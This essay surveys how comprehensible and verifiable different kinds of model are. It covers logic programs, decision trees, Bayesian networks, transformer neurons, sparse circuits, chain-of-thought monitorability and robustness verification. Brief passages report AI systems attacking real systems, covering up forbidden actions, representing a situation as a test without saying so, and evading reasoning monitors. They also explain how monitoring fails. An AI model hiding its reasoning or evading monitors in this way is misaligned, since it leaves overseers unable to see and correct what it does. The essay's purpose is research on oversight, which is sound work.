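Tests of logic programs have mostly measured whether people can use what a program has learned. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, proposed this standard in 1988 as the highest of three levels of machine learning. A weak learner gets better at predicting as it receives more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form. An ultra-strong learner also teaches it to people, who then perform better than they would after studying the data alone.

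Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, turned this into an experiment modelled on school reading tests. Participants study a short logic program and then answer questions about it, and the share of correct answers measures how comprehensible the program is. One sample program contains the rule

`p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), p1(Z,Y).`

Further lines state that `p1` holds between a father or mother and their child, that John is Mary's father and that Mary is Harry's mother. The question is whether `p(john,harry)` is true. It is, because `p` means "grandparent", but a reader has to work that out, whereas they would see it at once if the program used the words "grandparent" and "parent". Muggleton and colleagues found that comprehension depended both on how complex a program was and on whether it contained anonymous names like these.

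In their other experiment, participants could not work out a relationship from examples alone, but they could apply it correctly to new cases after reading the definition that a learning program had found. This was the first demonstration of Michie's ultra-strong standard. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that AI systems for scientific research should have to meet it.

A correct logic program can also make people perform worse. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses. A learning program produced rules for winning, and some participants saw explanations based on them. Compared with people who learned alone, participants played significantly better when the explanations were short and easy to carry out, and significantly worse when they were longer or harder to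 carry out.

The limits concern both the length of the rules and how much a person must keep in mind to use them. A rule for winning in two moves could be "make a move after which every reply by your opponent lets you win". This is short, but the player has to imagine every reply. The learning program could instead use the idea of a pair, two marks in a line whose third square is empty. The rule becomes "make a move that gives you two pairs and your opponent none", which the player can check by looking at the board. Both rules are logically correct and come from the same paradigm, but the second is much easier to use.

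The order of teaching matters too. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) found that people understood more when they learned simple concepts before complex ones.

Few experiments compare trees and rules directly. Muggleton and colleagues review several, and the results depend on the format and the task. In one survey, people rated decision trees as more understandable than rules. In a test by Huysmans and colleagues, people were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables, which list each combination of conditions in a grid, than with the other formats. Lakkaraju and colleagues compared sets of independent rules with ordered lists, in which a rule applies only if none of the earlier ones did. People asked to describe what a model was doing were three times as accurate with the sets. CORELS, Rudin's method for predicting reoffending, produces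 ordered lists, but they are very short, which may make them easier to describe and avoid most of this difficulty.

Even experts can struggle to understand decision trees. In early work on chess endgames, researchers trained trees to classify positions, using board features they had carefully chosen. Ai and colleagues report that chess experts found the resulting trees hard to understand because they were so complex.

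### Checking formal specifications

Logic is also used to specify what a system must do, and people then have to judge whether the specification is right. Siu, Leahy and Mann tested how well people do this in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023). The 62 participants, some of whom knew formal methods, read rules for an agent playing capture the flag on a grid and decided whether obeying them would guarantee that the agent stayed safe and completed its task. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "reach the flag within 20 steps and always stay two squares away from the opponent".

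Participants judged the specifications correctly 45% of the time on average. Some saw formulas, some saw a translation into ordinary words and some saw a decision tree, but none of these formats solved the problem. People tended to accept specifications, including faulty ones, and those who knew formal methods were particularly overconfident.

This is a serious problem for plans to put AI behind a verified gatekeeper, because those plans rely on people to audit the specification. The experiment used a small game and gave people no tools for exploring what the rules allowed. Software that showed an agent obeying the rules but still losing might have helped them considerably.

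### Bayesian networks with unnamed variables

Neither these experiments nor Barceló and colleagues' table include Bayesian networks, so their place in the ranking is supported mostly by argument. Bayesian networks also vary widely. In a naive Bayes model, the simplest kind, a single variable such as "will default" points to every feature. With yes/no features, this works like a points system, and the reasons for its decisions are easy to find. In an arbitrary Bayesian network, even calculating an exact probability is #P-hard.

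Loan officers can dispute the rows of a Bayesian network's tables only if they know what the variables mean. Learning algorithms can add hidden variables, which improve the model's predictions but don't correspond to any variable in the data. A row might then give a 30% default rate for applicants with H7 = 1 and H12 = 0, and no loan officer could judge whether that was plausible.

Even the labels on a hidden variable's values are arbitrary. Swapping 0 and 1 for H7 and rearranging the tables to match leaves every prediction about applicants the same. With 200 hidden yes/no variables, at least 2²⁰⁰ versions of the tables give identical predictions. The tables can also be very large, since a yes/no variable with ten others pointing to it needs 1,024 rows.

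Muehlhauser's doubt about networks with hundreds of unfamiliar nodes therefore seems justified. The closest experimental evidence comes from Muggleton and colleagues, who found that anonymous names made a difference even in programs of a few lines. A large network of unnamed variables probably ranks closer to a neural network than to a small Bayesian network that loan officers drew up themselves. Its one remaining advantage is that an auditor can see from a missing arrow that one variable has no direct influence on another.

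An auditor could try to name H7 by collecting the applicants for whom it is probably 1 and looking for something they have in common. If most of them had recently changed jobs, "recent job change" would be a reasonable guess. The auditor would then have to test that guess on other applicants. Researchers who try to understand neural networks do much the same with individual neurons.

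## How far transformers can be understood

Every layer of a transformer contains thousands of neurons, which process each token after the attention step. A neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the token's current list of numbers. It then multiplies a fixed vector by that activation and adds the result to the list, which goes on to the next layer. An auditor can try to name a neuron by collecting the passages that activate it most and looking for something they share, as with the hidden variable H7. For years, researchers who tried this often found that the passages had nothing obvious in common, which is one of the main reasons people call transformers opaque by nature.

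### Why neurons seemed to mix concepts

The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classification network, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) called such neurons "polysemantic" and concluded that individual neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Suppose a network with two neurons must represent three facts about loan applicants: a recent job change, self-employment and a foreign address. It can give each fact an arrow on a plane whose axes are the two neurons, with the arrows 120° apart, and add the arrows of the facts that are true. A later layer detects a fact by measuring how far the sum points in that fact's direction and treating negative results as zero. If only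 one fact is true, the result is 1 for that fact and 0 for the others. If two are true, both results fall to 0.5, so the method works well only when the facts seldom occur together. Each neuron responds to at least two of the facts, so someone who studies one neuron at a time will see an arbitrary mixture.

Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied its output instead. This method has the weakness Rudin found in explanations of black boxes, because the second network only approximates the first.

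### Evidence for readable neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) that a language model's own neurons give as sparse a description of its computation as sparse autoencoders do. They used the neurons to trace circuits, the connected parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in October with an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, which introduced the idea of superposition. He now thinks they misread it, because no later neuron recovers the car from the combination of dog neurons. When he retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features but the same size and training data, the share of easily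 interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated things together.

Cammarata examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started had rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He thinks many neurons that look mixed picked up new meanings by association. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

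His 90% is a preliminary estimate, and he says it depends on the cutoff below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one job. Treating the poles separately also raises the estimate, since a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one for positive activations and one for negative, counts as two clean poles.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested neurons more formally in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these groups for each token, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied. Given only the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because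 almost any description of a neuron for shipwrecks will separate shipwreck stories from random text. In a harder test, the model had to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Using these predictions in place of the neuron undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap (2026), working with Anthropic, examined what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. They describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs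 did not mention the name.

Their tool for reading outputs, the J-lens, estimates how a small change to the numbers at one layer affects what the model eventually writes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that it averages these effects over many positions in text, some so noisy that they spoil the average. Their improved version mostly discards the noisy positions and reveals intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably.

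Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to revisit three objections to studying neurons:

- Neurons were supposed to mix concepts. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.
- The same concept was supposed to look different from layer to layer. When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning across most of them.
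- Facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. They confirmed this, since they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The first result covers only what a neuron adds "at once", so one that adds unrelated concepts on different occasions could still pass.

### From neurons to whole models

Even with perfect labels for every neuron, a large transformer would be hard to audit because so many neurons contribute to each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons are needed on each token in 23 open models to keep the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. To explain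 one token of the largest model's output, an auditor would have to work out how about 286,000 labelled neurons combine. Muehlhauser had the same worry about rule bases with 100,000 rules.

Some of the apparent tidiness may also come from how mixture-of-experts models sort tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because each group of neurons received only certain kinds of token. The post does not establish whether this is true of the model Goodfire tested.

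In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers originally hoped to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone encountered it. Labels based on ordinary text may not make this possible. An older complaint about neurons was that their explanations change with the data set used to study them, and the situations that most worry safety researchers are often unlike anything in those data sets.

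Anthropic's interpretability team has largely set aside the goal of explaining a model completely. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Complete explanations have proved difficult, and the company has more urgent work for its researchers. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

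Translating a model's internal activity into text has worked better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the model being studied. One learns to describe a list of activations in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list is close to the original. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

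This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so a fluent description could still mislead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods. Lindsey writes that better monitors of a model's internal activations have become more urgent, because written reasoning may reveal less as models grow more capable.

Single neurons also have practical uses that don't require understanding the whole model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons chosen by their meaning generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that developers had deliberately hidden in test models.

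### Transformers trained to be sparse

Developers can also train a transformer to be easier to read, much as Rudin constrains a rule list to be short. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. They gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then had so few connections that the model had little room to spread a concept across many neurons.

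To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its error below a set level, and the part that remained was the circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

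The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. Early in the network, one neuron activates for either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention operation uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text, where the model writes the matching mark. When the researchers froze everything outside the circuits at its average value, the model could still do the tasks, but deleting the circuits made it perform much worse.

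Understanding a circuit also let Gao and colleagues predict mistakes. In another task, the model had to close a list with one bracket or two, and it chose by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The sparse model made this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An auditor who tested the model only on short lists would have had no reason to expect it.

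The researchers chose these circuits partly because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the best models. The researchers would like to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a "bridge" at each stage to translate between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and sent the change across the bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark.

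Circuits for 20 chosen tasks leave most of a model unexamined. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead sampled individual weights and tried to explain when each one mattered. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a rule describing those places. A weight passed only if its rule also worked reliably on ten new pieces of text. About 15% of the nonzero weights passed in OpenAI's sparse model and 10% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights in sparse models still have no short explanation. The low figures for ordinary models are compatible with Cammarata's 90% for neurons, because a weight is a single connection and a neuron combines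 thousands.

### Chain of thought and serial depth

Auditors can also read a language model's chain of thought, the text it writes before it answers. The transformer's design gives some reason to expect this text to be informative. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a transformer has to reason in text on hard enough tasks. While it produces a token, information moves only upwards through a fixed number of layers. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token and processes that token on the next pass. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can perform therefore has to go through the text.

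The limit applies to steps that must happen one after another. A network can add 1,024 payments in ten rounds, rather than 1,023 successive steps, by adding them in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses this idea to measure how much a model can compute without writing anything readable. It breaks the calculation into simple operations on at most two numbers, arranged so that as few as reasonably possible must happen in sequence. The model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of these operations between one readable point and the next.

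For example, a network with one input, two layers of four units and one output has a depth of at most nine steps. The first layer takes two steps, to multiply and apply relu. The second takes four, because it multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds and applies relu. The output takes three, to multiply and then add in two rounds. For the largest Gemma 3 model, the limit is 11,662 steps at its maximum text length, and doubling that length would add only 20.

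Other architectures can do far more hidden computation. The table gives a rough count of the hidden steps, each about the size of one layer, for hypothetical 60-layer systems. The counts are based on the analysis by Brown-Cohen and colleagues and later work on looped transformers.

| Architecture | Longest unreadable chain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that writes its reasoning | Number of layers | 60 |
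| Looped transformer, which runs its layers twice | Layers × loops | 120 |
| Recurrent network, which passes hidden numbers from token to token | Layers + tokens | 100,060 for 100,000 tokens |
| Transformer that reasons in hidden states and feeds them back in place of words | Layers × hidden steps | 60,000 for 1,000 steps |
| Model that rereads and rewrites a memory of activations | No fixed limit | – |

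These counts depend on which intermediate steps a person can read. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its opaque depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if people cannot read the intermediate drafts, and 1.1 times if they can.

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a rule for settling such cases before training begins. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a point as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code. Developers must not have added new symbols without human meanings or retrained the model to use the old ones as a code for some other kind of data. For a standard transformer with L layers, d numbers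 per token and a text of S tokens, the depth is then roughly

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17).

A model with 60 layers, 4,096 numbers per token and 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. If the same model reasoned in hidden states for 1,000 steps, its depth would be about 4.9 million. No open model that writes out its reasoning has a depth above 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth has grown slowly in recent years because developers have mostly added computation by letting models write more.

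The argument that limited depth forces a transformer to write out its reasoning applies only to long reasoning, such as a plan with many dependent stages. Important reasoning can be short enough to stay hidden. For example, a transformer can reject a loan applicant because of an address without mentioning it, since doing so takes very few steps.

### How training can spoil the text

The architecture can force a model to write, but it can't ensure that the writing means what it appears to mean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues attribute the writing's readability mainly to pretraining on human text, which teaches the model to use words roughly as people do. Later training that rewards correct answers adds a separate pressure, favoring whatever writing helps the model solve the problem. In March 2026 they thought this pressure was still weaker than the effect of pretraining, but warned that much more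 of this training could change that. This pressure is one part of Brandes's wider case against RL.

Developers can also train a model to do several steps in a single pass instead of writing them out. Sheffield and colleagues point out that this does not change the model's opaque depth, and neither does training that makes its text garbled. They accept this because they want a measure that a developer can calculate from the design alone. Opaque depth therefore measures how much hidden reasoning a model has room for, not how much it does.

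Recent models seem to do more of their reasoning without writing it out. According to Lindsey, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models also sometimes evade monitors of their reasoning. It is unclear why Astra is harder to monitor, though greater depth is one possible cause. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but Sheffield and colleagues note that the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models.

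Training models explicitly for monitorability can also improve it, even in models where it had already declined, according to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026). Researchers don't yet know how well the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion. The paper separates three ways in which monitoring fails: the text omits the relevant information, the text contains it in a form nobody can follow, or the monitor draws the wrong conclusion from clear text. Omission is the hardest to deal with, because a better monitor cannot recover what isn't there. *Monitorability Is Trainable* also warns that models' growing ability to solve problems without written reasoning casts doubt on the future of this kind of monitoring.

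*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) suggests regularly checking a model's chain of thought for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer). A chain of thought can have one without the other. For example, a bank's model might write a clear paragraph about an applicant's income but leave out the address that decided the case.

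### Separating architecture, training and tools

To find out what makes a model readable, researchers have to change one thing at a time. The best example for architecture is Cammarata's InceptionV1, an image classifier rather than a transformer, whose last layer became readable with the same size and training data. The best example for training is Gao and colleagues' comparison of sparse and ordinary transformers that predict code equally well. The "John" neuron shows the effect of tools, since it looked like a mixture until someone examined its output, and its weights stayed the same. The rise in readable neurons from 1.7% in 2023 to 90% in 2026 is harder to interpret, because the models, the tools and the standard for calling a neuron readable all changed.

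People can understand how the sparse transformers do particular tasks, so not every transformer is opaque in that sense. Nobody has understood a leading model as a whole, and the sparse models don't show that it's possible. Chain of thought also complicates the usual ranking of paradigms, because a standard transformer has to write down long reasoning that a recurrent network could do internally. Developers can give up this advantage by changing the architecture, and they can calculate a change's effect on depth before training. They can't calculate in advance whether the model's text will explain its decisions, so they have to test that after training and again after any further training.

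## What can be proved about each type of model

It is possible to prove something about a model without understanding how it works. The most common proofs are about robustness. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) calls a classifier *stable* on an input if no change within a stated limit alters its answer, and *robust* if the answer is also correct. Without the correctness condition, a model that gave every input the same answer would count as robust. A robustness proof covers every permitted change to an input, including those no tester would try, but it applies only to that input. Researchers therefore usually report the share of test cases for which they have a proof.

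The limit on an attacker's changes has two parts, a number k and a way of measuring changes. Depending on the measure, the attacker can change every feature by up to k, make changes that add up to at most k across all features, or change up to k features by any amount.

### Single trees and tree ensembles

Calzavara and colleagues give an example with three trees that each test the same number and vote yes or no. The first votes yes above 10, the second up to 12, and the third up to 17. The input is 11 and the correct answer is yes, so all three vote correctly. An attacker can move the number by up to 2, to anything from 9 to 13. Moving it to 9 makes the first tree vote no, and moving it to 13 makes the second vote no, but no number is both at most 10 and above 12. The third tree votes yes over the whole range. At least two of the three votes therefore stay correct, so the ensemble is robust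 on this input even though two of its trees are not.

A single tree is easy to check for stability against input errors. Suppose an applicant reports a balance of $63,000 and a credit score of 620, and the bank thinks the balance could be wrong by up to $2,000 and the score by up to 20 points. The loan tree has two leaves marked "refuse". One requires a balance below $60,000 and the other a score below 600. Even with the largest errors, the balance would be at least $61,000 and the score at least 600, so neither leaf would apply and the approval is stable.

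For a large tree, a computer gives each node a "box", which lists the range of values each feature can have for an input that reaches that node. The box at the top contains all possible inputs, and each test cuts one range in two. The computer then measures the distance from the applicant to the box of every leaf with the wrong answer. A tree with 1,000 nodes and 20 features has 20,000 ranges to fill in, so the time grows in proportion to nodes times features. Each test changes only one range, so Calzavara and colleagues keep a single box and update it as the computer moves through the tree. The time then grows in proportion to the number of nodes alone.

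No method can quickly (in polynomial time) check whether an attacker can fool any given tree ensemble, unless P = NP. Kantchelian and colleagues, whom Calzavara and colleagues cite, proved that this problem is NP-complete. A logic puzzle called 3-SAT shows why it is hard. The solver is given m conditions such as "A or B or not C" and must find yes/no values for the letters that satisfy all of them. For each condition, we can build a small tree that votes wrongly exactly when the condition holds, and then add m − 1 trees that always vote correctly. An attacker who can set the letters freely must fool all m small trees with the same input to win the majority vote, and that input solves the puzzle. A program that could quickly check any ensemble could therefore quickly solve any such puzzle.

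Calzavara and colleagues avoid the problem by training only ensembles that are easy to check, an approach they call verifiable learning. Their ensembles are "large-spread", meaning that if two trees test the same feature, their thresholds are more than 2k apart. When k is 2, thresholds of 10 and 12 break this rule, but 12 and 17 satisfy it. No input is then within reach of both thresholds. An attacker can fool the second tree by pushing an input of 14 down to 12, or the third by pushing an input of 16 past 17, but can't fool either tree with an input of 15.

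In a large-spread ensemble, attacks on different trees use different features, so they never conflict. The computer finds the smallest change that fools each tree, sorts these changes by size, and adds up just enough of the smallest ones to fool a majority of the trees. Suppose that, of five trees, three can be fooled by changes of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5, and the other two can't be fooled. An attacker whose changes can total at most 2 fails, because fooling three trees takes a total of 2.8. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2 succeeds, because each change is within the limit.

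Ordinary training doesn't produce such ensembles. In the random forests that Calzavara and colleagues trained, any two trees broke the rule, because many trees used the same important features with the same thresholds. Their algorithm starts with more trees than it needs and adds them one at a time, choosing whichever tree clashes with the others on the fewest features. It then moves clashing thresholds apart by random amounts and discards the tree if it cannot remove every clash.

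On four public data sets, the resulting ensembles took seconds to check on ordinary hardware and were more robust than standard ones. They were less accurate on unaltered inputs, a loss that Calzavara and colleagues call acceptable. The developer also has to choose k before training, and a large k leaves little room for thresholds. If a feature runs from 0 to 100, at most 25 trees can use it when k is 2, and at most five when k is 10.

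Boosted trees, which add up scores instead of counting votes, are harder to verify. An attacker may have to choose between a small change that barely moves the score and a larger one that moves it a lot. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) prove in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* that large-spread boosted ensembles are still quick to verify when each feature has its own limit on how much it can change, since the attacker can take the most damaging reachable leaf in each tree. When the limit is on the total change across all features, the attacker has to divide it among the trees, and the problem is NP-hard again. The researchers' algorithm for that case is still fast in practice, and they judge the models accurate enough to use.

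### Neural networks

The same puzzle can be written as a neural network. For the condition "A or B or C", a hidden unit can compute relu(1 − A − B − C), which is 0 if the condition is met (at least one letter is 1) and 1 if it isn't. The puzzle has a solution if some choice of zeros and ones makes every such unit 0. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying relu networks is NP-complete, as verifying tree ensembles is.

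Most verification tools start by calculating limits on what each layer can output, a method called bound propagation. For example, a network might have an input x between −1 and 1, hidden units relu(x) and relu(−x), and an output equal to their sum. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so adding their limits gives a maximum of 2. This is too high to prove the claim because the calculation treats the two units as independent, but they can't both be positive.

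One remedy, called branch and bound, is to split the problem at x = 0. In each half, one unit is always zero and the other is at most 1, which proves that the output is at most 1. The other remedy is to use sloping limits, which depend on x. Over this range, relu(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels x and gives a limit of 1 without splitting. The best tools use sloping limits first and split only where these are too loose. Each split can double the number of cases, so 30 splits can produce about a billion.

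*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which such tools have a limited time on each problem to prove that a network meets a requirement or produce a counterexample. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the problems involved networks of only about 4,000 parameters. Excluding those, it settled 91%.

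| Networks | Parameters | Requirement | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers for chatbots | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence gets the right class | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten rules about when to advise a turn | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel value | 123 of 200 |
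| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | The label survives small pixel changes | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to anything from one pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 |

The aircraft networks are a good measure of progress because researchers have used them since 2017. Some of the original checks took days and others never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 checks within a limit of about two minutes per check.

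The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, but some of its problems involve changing only a single pixel. The transformer set also excludes easy problems and any for which its designers found a counterexample, so the success rates in different rows aren't directly comparable. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This is weak evidence, because a faulty tool that always answered "proved" could score just as well on problems chosen this way, and the judges penalised ACT on ten problems elsewhere.

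Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, much as Calzavara and colleagues do with trees. One such network labels 83.5% of a set of small photographs correctly. With up to 1,000 seconds per photograph, α,β-CROWN proved that the label was robust to changes of 2/255 for 66.0% of them and ran out of time on 6.6%.

The tools can be wrong. To test them, the competition includes 100 logic puzzles written as networks, half with solutions and half without, so the organisers already know every answer. The judges penalised one simple tool on 14 of these, and on another test they penalised even α,β-CROWN once. Many tools also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer running the network rounds numbers, which can matter when an output is very close to a threshold. Ladner and colleagues would like to eventually require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program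 can check.

### Transformers

Attention makes transformers harder to verify because it multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) seek tighter limits on these products in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. Suppose q and k each lie between 0 and 2. Their product is then at most 2q and also at most 2k. If q is 2 and k is 0, the product is 0, but the first limit allows 4. The second limit is exact in that case, but it allows 4 when q is 0 and k is 2, where the product is again 0.

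Taking the smaller of the two limits is better everywhere, but the result is no longer a flat surface, and the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of layers. Liu and colleagues rewrite the smaller limit as 2q − relu(2q − 2k), which lets them use methods already developed for relu. In 1,400 tests on ten small models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, their method was more precise than the previous best on most tasks, though slower. They say the verification of transformers is still "at a very early stage".

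The largest language model in these studies is GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether its next token would stay the same if the lists of numbers representing the input tokens changed slightly. On the version with 124 million parameters, they certified 40–54% of their samples, depending on the safety margin. They believe nobody had verified a transformer of that size from end to end before. These certificates are less certain than a full proof because one part of the calculation uses an error estimate based on samples, multiplied by the safety margin. On a version with 355 million parameters, checking each sample took about 45 minutes.

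The permitted changes were also tiny, only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token by Zhang and colleagues' calculation. A certificate therefore covers slight changes to the numbers that represent a sentence, but not a change to even one word.

Proofs about one part of a transformer can be stronger. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads (attention operations that run side by side) in GPT-2's first layer that find repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences with a repeated name. For a very small permitted change, they proved that one head would keep attending to the same token in all 60 sentences, but they could prove this for the other head in only one sentence. Someone who looked only at the original sentences might have given both heads the same label and expected them to be equally dependable.

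Proofs about frontier models are much further off. The largest open model in Li and colleagues' safety tests has 235 billion parameters, about 1,900 times as many as the smaller GPT-2. Its answers can also run to thousands of tokens, while the GPT-2 certificates cover only one token. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that nobody has an adequate mathematical description of the space of texts and of the changes that preserve their meaning. It still predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

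A less demanding aim is to prove that harmful outputs are rare. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) does this and notes that earlier methods for rare behaviour gave estimates with no guarantee of accuracy. But any limit on the probability of harmful output depends on where the prompts come from. If one prompt in a billion produces a dangerous answer, ordinary users may never find it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly.

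### Bayesian classifiers and logic programs

A Bayesian network outputs probabilities, which a bank, for example, can turn into yes/no decisions by applying a cut-off. Chan and Darwiche showed in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2003) how to compile such decisions into a decision graph (a tree whose branches can rejoin).

For example, suppose the odds of default start at 1 to 4. A missed payment multiplies them by 4, while a recent job change and a high debt each multiply them by 2. The absence of any of these three halves the odds. The bank refuses anyone whose odds are at least 1 to 1. Without a missed payment, the odds can't rise above 1 to 2, so the bank always approves the loan. With a missed payment, the bank refuses if the applicant also has a recent job change or a high debt. The classifier reduces to these three questions, and an auditor can see at once that paying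 off a debt never turns an approval into a refusal.

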